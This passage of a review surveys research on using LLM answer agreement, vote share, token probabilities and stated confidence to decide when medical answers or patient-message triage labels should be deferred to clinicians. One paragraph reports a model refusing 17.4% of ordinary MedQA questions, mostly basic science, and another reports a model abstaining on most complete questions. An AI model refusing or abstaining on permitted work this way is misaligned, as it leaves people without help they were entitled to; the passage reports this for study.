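| MedQA (US licensing examination style) | 60.3% | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance examinations) | 56.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe, from a research abstract) | 79.0% | 77.2% | 75.2% |

The apparent gain from voting depends on the baseline. On MedMCQA, the vote beat a single reasoned answer by 4.0 points but a direct answer by only 1.1. On PubMedQA, it did worse than both. This surprised the researchers, although voting theory allows for such losses.

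Singhal and colleagues tested deferral by sampling 41 answers to each MedQA question and withholding the questions with the least agreement. With 45% of the questions withheld, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%. Accuracy without deferral was 67.6%, but that figure comes from an 11-sample vote, so the two are not exactly comparable. Together they imply that the model answered about 49% of the withheld questions correctly. A clinician who answered 80% of them correctly would bring the system's overall accuracy to about 81%.

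### A pre-registered comparison

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, preregistered a much broader comparison. They used five datasets and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run locally. One dataset contained real emergency-department records, and its terms of use prohibited sending clinical text to outside services. The task there was to predict the patient's disposition, meaning where the patient went after leaving the department. The other four were PubMedQA, LongHealth (questions about long fictional patient records), BioASQ (questions from biomedical experts) and MedHallu (a test of recognising false medical answers).

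The researchers first tested whether better prompting could prevent errors. They tried 12 techniques, from direct answering to several rounds of self-checking, and ran each combination of technique, model and dataset with ten random seeds. Across four main models, they compared a technique with the baseline 176 times. Accuracy was significantly higher with the technique in 52 comparisons and significantly lower in 54. The best technique added 2.9 points.

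In a separate run, each model answered every question ten times from a plain prompt without solved examples. Majority voting over the ten samples raised accuracy by 0.15 percentage points, or three more correct answers in 2,000. Eryılmaz and colleagues then ranked the questions by answer entropy and withheld the half on which the samples disagreed most. The table gives their results for four of the datasets.

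| Dataset | Items scored | AUROC of answer entropy (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy on the retained half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 1,559 | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | 1,040 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | 1,990 | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| Emergency disposition | 1,930 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

Withholding half the questions at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average. The researchers also tested random withholding, and selecting questions by entropy did better on all four datasets. The gain also depends on the number of errors available to remove, which may be why BioASQ gained as much as LongHealth despite its lower AUROC.

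System accuracy rises less than accuracy on the retained questions. When exactly half the questions are withheld, a gain of 10.2 points on the retained half means the model is 10.2 points less accurate on the other half than on the whole set. If clinicians answered the withheld LongHealth questions only as accurately as the model answered the whole set, system accuracy would rise by half the gain, or 5.1 points. On the emergency data it would rise by about 2 points, still many times the effect of voting.

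Some answers were free text, which the researchers had to group before computing entropy. Grouping them by fixed rules gave an AUROC of 0.686. The more elaborate method used in semantic entropy, which groups answers by whether they imply one another, gave 0.692, so it made almost no difference for short medical answers.

### Why disagreement finds some errors and misses others

Eryılmaz and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to self-agreement, which is how consistently a model answers the same question when asked repeatedly. On LongHealth, self-agreement averaged 0.94 when the answer was correct and 0.77 when it was wrong, so a threshold between those values would separate many right answers from wrong ones. On the emergency data, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79, so any threshold that excluded most errors would also exclude most correct answers.

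The researchers describe the detectable errors as arbitrary and the others as confident and reproducible. Their averages also suggest a second cause. Wrong answers were about equally consistent on the two datasets (0.77 and 0.79), but correct answers were much less consistent on the emergency data. A model's responses about a patient's disposition may vary even when its final answer is correct, perhaps because the record does not contain enough information to decide. Disagreement would then reflect the difficulty of the whole task and do little to identify errors.

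### What a gain in accuracy costs

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, found that voting had a much larger effect, but mainly in one model. They tested Google's Gemma-3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters and the medically tuned MedGemma versions of the two larger ones. The next table shows accuracy on MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 medical questions. The last column divides the extra output tokens used by a five-answer vote by the accuracy gain over a direct answer, using the researchers' estimates of 20 tokens for a direct answer and 1,000 for the vote.

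| Model | One direct answer | One reasoned answer | Vote of five reasoned answers | Extra output tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9% | 61.7% | 76.9% | 5,800 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3% | 58.4% | 61.2% | 16,600 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2% | 46.6% | 49.2% | 49,000 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1% | 40.2% | 41.7% | No gain |
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6% | 27.7% | 27.3% | No gain |

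Including the input, the vote costs about 15 times as much as a direct answer and five times as much as a single reasoned one. With the two smallest models, the clinic would pay more and get worse labels. The comparison with single reasoned answers is also not perfectly matched, because they used a temperature of 0.2 and the votes used 0.7.

MedGemma 27B's gain of 15.2 points from voting over a single reasoned answer did not carry over to other questions. On 655 questions from Israeli specialist examinations, which are less likely to have appeared in training data, the gain was 2.8 points, within the margin of error. On PubMedQA, with the relevant abstract in the prompt, the vote scored 75.2% and a single reasoned answer scored 77.4%. *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, also reports a small average gain from voting, of 1.3 points.

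The form of the answers probably explains part of the difference from Eryılmaz and colleagues' 0.15 points. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula voted over written chains of reasoning, which can proceed in many different ways. Eryılmaz and colleagues' plain prompts left less room for variety, as does a prompt that asks only for a category name.

The same number of tokens can instead go to one longer answer. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula prompted the models to keep reasoning until they had written at least 1,024 tokens. MedGemma 27B scored 80.1% on MIRAGE this way, better than with the vote. But when the prompt included the PubMedQA abstract, long reasoning lowered its accuracy to 70.1%. The smaller MedGemma 4B changed 13.2% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. Triage resembles the condition with the abstract, since the message usually contains the facts the model has to apply.

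To test whether disagreement among samples signals a wrong answer, the researchers counted how many different options appeared among the five answers to each of 7,200 four-option questions. All five samples agreed 15.3% of the time when the majority answer was correct, compared with 0.7% when it was wrong. At most two options appeared in 64.2% of correct votes and 24.7% of wrong ones. These percentages correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73. The AUROC pools models of very different ability, so it may partly reflect stronger models being both more accurate and more consistent.

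If half of the majority answers were correct, accepting only unanimous votes would give about 96% selective accuracy but only 8% coverage. Accepting votes with up to two different options would raise coverage to 44% and lower selective accuracy to 72%. A clinic could safely accept answers from models this variable in few cases.

Eryılmaz and colleagues call disagreement an essentially free signal, which is true for a clinic that already pays for repeated samples. A clinic that would otherwise ask the model once must pay for the extra samples, and the results on voting suggest that it should weigh their cost mainly against the benefit of deferral.

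### Results on newer models

Newer models make few errors on the older question sets, so voting over repeated runs can correct little. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA from a plain prompt. The older GPT-4 Turbo had reached 90.2% with Medprompt, a method that combines solved examples, written reasoning and a vote over runs with the answer options in different orders. The same kind of vote still improved o1-preview's score on every set tested. By October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol at its low reasoning setting answered 96.86% of MedQA correctly with a single answer per question, according to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026), which left only 40 of the 1,273 questions for any method to correct.

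Reasoning also changes the errors that remain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. On a set of hard four-option science questions, the chance that two wrong answers to a question matched was higher with reasoning on, rising from 0.65 to 0.77 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.74 in the larger, and matching errors are harder to outvote. But reasoning also made it less common for fewer than half the samples to be right. The average share of problems where this happened fell from 37% to 14%, so fewer problems needed a vote.

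*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested repeated sampling on a law school admission exam. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, gave the same answer five times on 89–95% of 1,037 practice questions. For GPT-5, voting raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper treats this gain as negligible, although voting corrected 18 of roughly 28 initial errors and introduced no new ones. On a separate official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 made the same errors every time, so voting changed nothing. Small models gave consistent answers on only 35–45% of the practice questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 points.

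Deferral can still help a strong model when the task is harder. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared voting and deferral on nonmedical tasks, using AI agents, which work through a task in several steps. A vote over three GPT-5 runs raised accuracy from 79.6% to 80.1%. All three runs agreed on 55.2% of questions, and accuracy on those was 88.1%. The vote must therefore have been right on about 70% of the remaining questions. A reviewer who got 90% of the remaining questions right would raise system accuracy by about 9 points.

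Some current models barely vary their answers, even when they are often wrong, so repeated sampling gives little sign of which answers are errors. Freyer and colleagues also tested decision models, which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. One of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave the same label in all three runs on each of the 1,271 MedQA questions it answered. Of these labels, 137 were wrong, and any rule based on agreement would have accepted them all. The model's probabilities were more useful, since only 26 of the 979 answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were wrong. At the same cutoff, another decision model, Solar Decide Flash, had 96 errors among 752 answers. A clinic that uses such probabilities therefore still has to set the threshold separately for each model.

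Voting across different models has also done little to improve accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, combined 12 models on 3,076 medical questions. The full committee answered 88.0% correctly, and the best single model 88.3%. The best four-model committee reached 89.4%, but it cost about three times as much as the best single model, and the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results.

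Refusals complicate deferral in some models. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. The model refused 17.4% of MedQA questions and answered 96.6% of the rest correctly. The refused questions were mostly basic science, and three other models correctly answered most of the questions it missed. Sending every refusal to a clinician would add work without finding the difficult cases.

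Harder question sets leave more room for both methods to help. On MedXpertQA, which has specialist-level questions, Okonkwo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 54.6% and Fable 5 scored 66.1% on the questions it answered. Repeated answers can also disagree much more on clinical tasks than on examinations. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed two clinical benchmarks five times each under two conditions. All five answers were identical on between 29.7% and 74.9% of questions, depending on the benchmark and the condition. These answers could contain several items, which makes exact agreement rarer than in a task with one label. The standard deviation of the overall score was at most 0.4 points, which shows that the average can be stable while many individual answers change.

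### Limits of examination questions

Large question sets make small differences measurable. With MedQA's 1,273 questions, the 95% margin around an accuracy of 67.6% is about 2.6 points, and comparing two methods on the same questions usually narrows it. A clinic with 100 labelled messages would have a margin of about 9 points and could easily mistake random variation for a gain from voting.

The official answers are more reliable in some question sets than in others. Nananukul and Kejriwal's 12 models all missed the same 0.9% of MedQA questions and the same 8.4% of PubMedQA questions, where the line between "yes" and "maybe" is often debatable. On most of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same unofficial answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed all 107 of these questions and judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65. Some answers counted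 as stable errors may therefore be correct, and disputed labels could partly explain why disagreement detected errors poorly on PubMedQA.

The options can also help the model. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Triage models are also given their categories, but these are the same for every message, whereas examination options vary with the question and may reveal what it is about. Some models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, which suggests that they had been trained on some of them. A memorised answer is likely to be correct and consistent, so agreement may predict accuracy better on these questions than on new patients.

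Examinations also leave out much of what makes clinical classification difficult. Exam questions normally include enough information for one answer to be best, while a patient's message may omit the fact that decides its urgency. Examiners also choose questions to test knowledge, so the mix of easy and hard cases differs from a clinic's. The 45% of questions that Singhal and colleagues withheld is therefore weak evidence of how many messages a clinic would have to review.

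Agreement between repeated samples can also fail to flag errors on rare classes. If 2% of messages are emergencies, a model that always answers "not an emergency" is right 98% of the time but misses every emergency. Its samples always agree, so no agreement threshold would send those emergencies to a clinician. Multiple-choice sets cannot reveal this failure because the clinical meaning of the letters A to D changes from question to question, so no letter stands for a rare, dangerous class.

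## How well agreement measures confidence

When nine of ten samples give the same label, the vote share of 0.9 estimates how often the model would give that label if asked again. Labels with that vote share may be right more or less than 90% of the time, because nothing in the sampling procedure makes the two rates equal.

Changing the temperature can change a label's vote share without changing how often the label is right. Suppose a model picks one of two labels with a single token, and labels with a long-run vote share of 0.60 at a temperature of 1 are right 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises their vote share to about 0.69, but a large vote still picks the same labels, so they are still right only 60% of the time. A clinic can tell whether its vote shares are calibrated only by checking them against cases with known labels.

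### Twenty answers to each of 94 ultrasound cases

Han and colleagues ran this check on several confidence scores. They used 94 multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had up to five images and a brief note of the patient's age, sex and complaint or history. The website's users, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59% across the cases. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o answered each case 20 times and gave a confidence from 0% to 100% each time.

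Voting helped one model, Claude, whose accuracy rose from 48.9% with its first answer to 55.3% with a vote of ten or twenty answers, a gain of six cases. With 20 votes, GPT-4o gained three cases (43.6% to 46.8%), GPT-5 gained one (67.0% to 68.1%) and Gemini lost two (74.5% to 72.3%), and none of these changes was statistically significant. The baseline was a single answer per case, so an unlucky first run may explain part of Claude's gain.

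The researchers then tested how well five scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The scores were the confidence stated with the first answer, the average stated confidence across all answers that agreed with the majority, vote share, normalised entropy and a combined score. The combined score multiplies an option's vote share by the average confidence stated for it, and each case takes the highest score among its options. For example, if 12 of 20 answers choose an option with an average confidence of 80%, that option's combined score is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The first table gives the AUROC of each score.

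| Model | First stated confidence | Average stated confidence | Vote share | Normalised entropy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The second table gives the expected calibration error, for which lower is better.

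| Model | First stated confidence | Average stated confidence | Vote share | Normalised entropy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Vote share distinguished correct from incorrect answers fairly well for Gemini and GPT-5, but hardly better than chance for GPT-4o. It was also poorly calibrated. If vote share exceeded accuracy at every level, the calibration errors imply that it averaged between 0.86 and 0.89 for all four models, while the accuracy of the majority answer ranged from 47% to 72%. GPT-4o repeated its answers about as often as Gemini did but was right far less often.

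### What the combined score adds

The combined score had the highest AUROC in three of the four models and the lowest calibration error in three. One reason for the higher AUROC is that the combined score can rank unanimous cases, which all have a vote share of 1.0. The model may state a confidence of 95% for one unanimous case and 80% for another. The stated confidence adds information about each case, which Rabanser and Papernot found necessary for a meaningful improvement in ranking.

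The combined score may be better calibrated mostly because multiplying a vote share by a number below 1 lowers it, which helps any model whose vote shares are too high. Even if a model stated 80% confidence for every answer, the combined score would reduce its overconfidence without improving the ranking. Normalised entropy is also lower than vote share when agreement is high but incomplete. With five options, an 18–2 split gives a vote share of 0.90 and a normalised entropy of 0.80. Han and colleagues suggest that entropy was better calibrated because it reflects the spread of the losing votes, but the two scores had almost the same AUROC, so entropy's lower values are at least as likely an explanation.

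The study had only 94 cases, which also limits what it can show. The 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.90 with vote share and 0.73 to 0.92 with the combined score. Across the four models, the combined score's AUROC was higher by 0.01 to 0.05, but each interval was about 0.2 wide. Calibration error is unstable too, because spreading 94 cases over ten bins leaves some nearly empty. Han and colleagues devised the combined score after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases, so they call for a test on other data. For now, a clinic that already collects votes could ask for a confidence with each answer at little extra cost, and check whether the combined score ranks its own cases better than vote share does.

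About ten samples were enough for stable results. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and more than 29 minutes to answer it 20 times, although sending the requests at the same time can shorten the wait.

### Stated confidence

Asking for a percentage is the cheapest option, since it needs only one answer. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested it on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Six models first answered each question, and a second prompt asked them to rate how certain the answer was. Three of these models also took part in the ultrasound study, with very different results:

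| Model | Accuracy, MedMCQA | Calibration error, MedMCQA | Accuracy, ultrasound cases | Calibration error, ultrasound cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.06 | 67.0% | 0.18 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 0.06 | 48.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.13 | 43.6% | 0.47 |

The two studies used different prompts, but the simplest explanation is that models state high confidence whatever the task. The ultrasound figures are consistent with an average stated confidence of 83% to 90%. That would be about right for a model that answers nearly 90% of questions correctly, but far too high for one that answers half of them correctly. Good calibration on examination questions may therefore mostly mean that the questions were easy for the model.

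Even within MedMCQA, calibration varied by subject. The average calibration error across the six models was 0.04 for questions about the skin and 0.14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. More accurate models were not always better calibrated, since Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy of the six but the second-worst calibration.

Stated confidence also tends to rank answers poorly. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 licensing-examination questions. The models nearly always gave a confidence above 80%, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. With so few distinct values, many right and wrong answers had the same score. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for the smallest model, Phi-3-Mini,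 to 0.70 for GPT-4o.

### Token probabilities

In the same experiment, Bentegeac and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to the letter it chose. The AUROC of this probability was higher in every model, from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o. A clinic using the threshold that best separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers would have accepted about 72% of the answers. Of those, 98% were correct, compared with 66% of the rest. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same questions.

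If a model answers with a single token at a temperature of 1, and the software does not cut off unlikely tokens, a label's token probability equals its long-run vote share. One request can then provide the value that ten samples estimate. Token probability is also more finely graded, so it can rank cases on which all ten samples agree.

The probability a model assigns to its answer has the same weakness as vote share, because it describes what the model is likely to write. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) subtitled their paper *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* "next-word probability is not pre ...". Pre-test probability is the chance, before a test result is known, that a patient has a disease. Bentegeac and colleagues found that all nine models tended to be overconfident by this measure too. The best thresholds lay between 91% and almost 100%, so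 a clinic that accepted every answer with a probability above 90% would have let through many avoidable errors.

Token probabilities are also not always available. Bentegeac and colleagues could not include Claude or Gemini because their interfaces did not provide token probabilities at the time, and OpenAI withholds them for its reasoning models. Token probabilities are less informative when a model reasons in writing before answering. The probability of the final label then depends on the one chain of reasoning that came before it, and may be high even if another chain would have led to a different label. Repeated sampling includes the variation between chains.

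This may help explain why an earlier comparison favoured sampling. Savage, Wang and Gallo (2024), in *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on three sets of open-ended patient scenarios. Agreement between samples performed better than both token probability and stated confidence, which was consistently too high. The best measure of agreement compared the meanings of the answers and had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79. In free text, token probabilities also reflect the choice of wording.

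Token probability is therefore the natural first choice, when available, for a classifier that returns only a label. Vote share is more useful when the model writes out its reasoning or the interface doesn't provide token probabilities. Neither measure is guaranteed to rank cases well. In the ultrasound study, vote share had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.79, similar to the range of results for answer entropy in Eryılmaz and colleagues' comparison.

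### Offering the option to abstain

A clinic could instead add "not enough information" to the model's list of categories. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this on about 2,000 questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a commercial collection of clinical questions. They prepared each question in four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without the fact most important to the answer.

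The measure of uncertainty was the size of a prediction set, a list of options built to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. A longer list means more uncertainty. Adding the option to abstain lengthened the lists much more than removing the key fact did. Some of this increase is automatic, because the new option can be included in the list. In one test of GPT-4.1 nano on MedQA, the lists averaged five options before the addition and six afterwards, so they included every available option both times.

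The extra uncertainty rarely led to abstention. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models never abstained, even when the key fact was missing. With direct answers on MedQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 82% on the original questions to 65% when the fact was missing and the model could abstain, so it answered about a third of the questions incorrectly. The basic prompt may have discouraged abstention, since it told the models to make their best effort to select the correct answer.

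Reviewers also judged 49 of the incomplete questions for themselves and decided that abstaining was right for 38. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38 and on two of the other 11.

Qwen2.5 7B had the opposite problem. Prompted to reason step by step, it abstained on 60% of the complete MedQA questions and 71% of the incomplete ones. Abstaining was of some use, because the model was right on about 68% of the complete questions it did answer, compared with 53% when it had to answer them all. But adding four solved examples to the prompt cut its abstention rate on complete questions to 17%. A clinic that relies on the option to abstain has little control over how many cases it will have to review, whereas with vote share it can set the threshold according to how many cases its staff can handle.

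### When confidence exceeds accuracy

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions written to mislead, unlike the ultrasound cases, which were only difficult. Each question invites a familiar line of thought but contains a detail that makes it wrong. For example, one patient takes an anticoagulant, a common clue to bleeding in the brain, but has no brain and so cannot have such a bleed. In 53 questions, one option was to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the four best models (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1) scored between 48% and 52%.

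Kim and colleagues had each model answer every question 15 times and used the agreement and entropy of the answers as confidence scores. By both measures, even the best models were overconfident, and smaller models more so. The procedure may have exaggerated this overconfidence. They set the temperature to 0 where they could and varied the answers by changing the patient's age by up to ten days, which probably produced less disagreement than ordinary sampling would. The models are also old, and current ones may answer more of these questions correctly.

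The best model, DeepSeek-R1, did not vary much in its answers to questions that were hard for people. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of its 15 runs on nine of these questions, in at most four runs on eight, and in five to ten runs on the other three. Disagreement among a model's samples is therefore an uncertain guide to which cases clinicians find difficult.

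Measured confidence can also rise much more than accuracy when the prompting method changes. Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, gave eight models 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures and asked them to estimate how likely each seizure was to have started in each of seven brain regions. The correct answers came from patients who had no more seizures after surgeons removed the region. Under self-consistency, a model produced five reasoned estimates, and the software kept the one closest to their median.

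Self-consistency raised confidence by 35% on average compared with a plain prompt. It also raised the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 10 points. A single answer with written reasoning already raised the F1 score by 9.6 points, so most of the gain came from the reasoning. GPT-4, the strongest model with the plain prompt, improved only from 52.3 to 53.4. The Brier score also improved, so the added confidence had some basis, but a 35% rise in confidence does not indicate a similar rise in accuracy.

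The result applies only indirectly to vote share. Dani and colleagues calculated confidence by applying the normalised entropy formula to the model's stated likelihoods for the seven regions, and did not measure how many of the five answers agreed. The paper therefore provides evidence about stated confidence under self-consistency, but little about whether a 4–1 vote is more reliable than a 3–2 vote.

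### Recalibration on local cases

A clinic can correct overconfident vote shares by replacing them with measured accuracies. It runs the model on its threshold-setting set, with the prompt, temperature and number of samples it will use in practice, and counts how often the winning label is right at each level of agreement. In this invented example, a clinic samples ten answers to each of 300 messages:

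| Votes for the winning label | Messages | Correct labels | Measured accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 160 | 89% (83–93%) |
| 8 or 9 | 70 | 51 | 73% (61–82%) |
| 7 or fewer | 50 | 24 | 48% (35–61%) |

The software can now show 89% instead of 100% beside a unanimous label. But the ranking stays the same, so no threshold can separate the 20 wrong unanimous labels from the 160 right ones.

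In the ultrasound study, recalibration could remove most of GPT-4o's overconfidence by lowering its scores to around 47%, the accuracy of its majority answers. But its vote shares hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, so nearly every case would then have a score close to 47%. The scores would be well calibrated but almost useless for deciding which cases to defer. Gemini's vote shares were also too high, but they distinguished right from wrong answers much better, so recalibrated scores could support a useful threshold for deferral.

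The main practical difficulty is getting enough labelled cases. In the example, the interval for messages with eight or nine votes is about 20 points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 300 messages at that level of agreement, and several times as many in total. Boie and colleagues found differences between specialties, which is a reason to recalibrate separately for different kinds of case, but that takes more labels still. Checking a rare category such as emergencies, whose errors barely affect the overall figures, also takes more labels. The corrected scores will always look well calibrated on the cases used to calculate them, so the clinic should also test them on other cases.

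The measured accuracies may no longer hold when the model or prompt changes. Dani and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to act as an expert epileptologist, instead of an AI assistant, raised its confidence by 9% and its F1 score by about 14%. A clinic that makes even a small change like this needs to rerun its labelled cases.

### Progress in newer models

Newer models are better calibrated, but their confidence is not consistently better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on two nonclinical benchmarks. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence after finishing.

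Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents that could complete a task still often failed to do so every time. The researchers conclude that consistency and discrimination have improved little. These scores were based on the confidence agents stated on long tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about votes on a clinical label. They do suggest that a clinic should measure discrimination again when it adopts a new model, even if the new model's confidence percentages are more accurate.

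Errors in the answer key can make a model look worse calibrated than it is. Earlier work had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks improved measured calibration, because an agent that confidently solves a task with a wrong official answer appears overconfident. A clinic's own labels may also be wrong, so if a unanimous vote disagrees with the recorded label, a second clinician should check the case before the clinic counts it as an error.

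## Tests on patient records and messages

Patients' messages and records rarely come with an official answer, so researchers who test deferral on them have to find both reference labels and a signal for accepting or deferring each case. Eryılmaz and colleagues found that disagreement among repeated samples was a weak signal on emergency-department records. Other researchers have compared two models, combined several prompts or used a probability from a single answer.

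### Patient messages accepted when two models agree

Zhou and Li's triage study gives the most detailed results for individual categories. Of its 300 test messages, 144 belonged in self-care, 93 in routine visit, 37 in urgent review and 26 in emergency referral. Each model classified each message once, at a temperature of 0. The simulated system accepted a label when two different models gave the same one, and otherwise sent the message to a human.

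Across five pairs of models, coverage ranged from 57% to 68%, and between 54% and 60% of the accepted labels were correct. Labeling all 300 messages as self-care would have been correct 48% of the time. The most accurate pair was two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They agreed on 192 messages, a coverage of 64%, and 115 of these labels were correct. The next table gives the precision of each label, the share of messages given that label that belonged in the category.

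| Label from both models | Messages | Correct | Precision | Precision across all five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 72 | 66 | 91.7% | 90.7–97.9% |
| Routine visit | 41 | 26 | 63.4% | 54.0–63.4% |
| Urgent review | 59 | 14 | 23.7% | 23.7–27.0% |
| Emergency referral | 20 | 9 | 45.0% | 45.0–55.6% |

Zhou and Li also calculated an F1 score for each category under their assumption of perfect reviewers. Working back from those scores gives the outcome for the messages that truly belonged in each category:

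| True category | Messages | Accepted with the right label | Accepted with a wrong label | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 144 | 66 | 28 | 50 |
| Routine visit | 93 | 26 | 33 | 34 |
| Urgent review | 37 | 14 | 8 | 15 |
| Emergency referral | 26 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 300 | 115 | 77 | 108 |

Neither model rated any emergency below urgent review, so the eight wrongly accepted emergencies all joined the urgent queue, where patients may wait up to 48 hours. They make up 31% of the emergencies but 4% of the accepted labels, so correcting all eight would raise selective accuracy only from 60% to 64%. Even with perfect reviewers, system accuracy would be 74%.

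Selective accuracy can rise even while the system misses more urgent cases, so a clinic that tracked only this figure could mistake such a change for an improvement. Suppose a new prompt corrected 20 of the 45 false urgent labels but also changed the 14 correct ones to routine visit. Selective accuracy would rise from 60% to 63%, although none of the urgent messages the system accepted would have the right label.

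### Why agreement was reliable only for self-care

Part of the explanation is that self-care accounted for 48% of the messages and urgent review for only 12%, so a label assigned at random would be right four times as often for self-care. The models were also much better at recognising self-care. Llama and Qwen agreed on that label for 46% of the self-care messages and only 4% of the others. They agreed on urgent review for 38% of the urgent messages, but also for 17% of the rest. Even if urgent messages were as common as self-care ones, these rates would give the urgent label a precision of about 67%, well below 92%.

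The prompt probably contributed to the false urgent labels. Its rules required every model to choose the more serious of two neighbouring levels when in doubt, and not to use self-care for active or worsening symptoms. A model that followed these rules would choose self-care only when it found little reason for concern, so a shared self-care label is fairly strong evidence that the label is correct. Doubtful messages of many kinds would move up to urgent review. Because both models had the same instructions, they could agree on an unnecessarily urgent label even if neither had found good evidence for it.

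Missing information is another likely cause. Zhou and Li point out that the urgent category lies between routine follow-up and a clear emergency, and that placing a message there often depends on how symptoms have changed or what risks the patient has. Patients may not mention these details. Neither more samples from the first model nor a second model reading the same message can supply them.

These results support a different acceptance rule for each label. If the clinic accepted only shared self-care labels, coverage would fall to 24% and selective error to 8% (95% interval 4% to 17%). None of the six errors was an emergency. Zhou and Li suggest testing this kind of rule with regular audits while clinicians continue to review every urgent or emergency label. *Machine learning with asymmetric abstention for biomedical decision-making*, which used older kinds of classifier, likewise found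 that treating the classes differently worked better than a symmetric rule on imbalanced medical data.

The sample was too small to show that such a rule is safe. None of the 26 emergencies was rated below urgent review, but the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 11%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Zhou and Li report an interval of 0% to 0% because they calculated it by resampling the same messages, which cannot produce an error that the original sample lacks. They also used keywords to include more possible emergencies than an ordinary inbox would contain. If urgent messages are rarer in practice, the urgent label will be wrong even more often.

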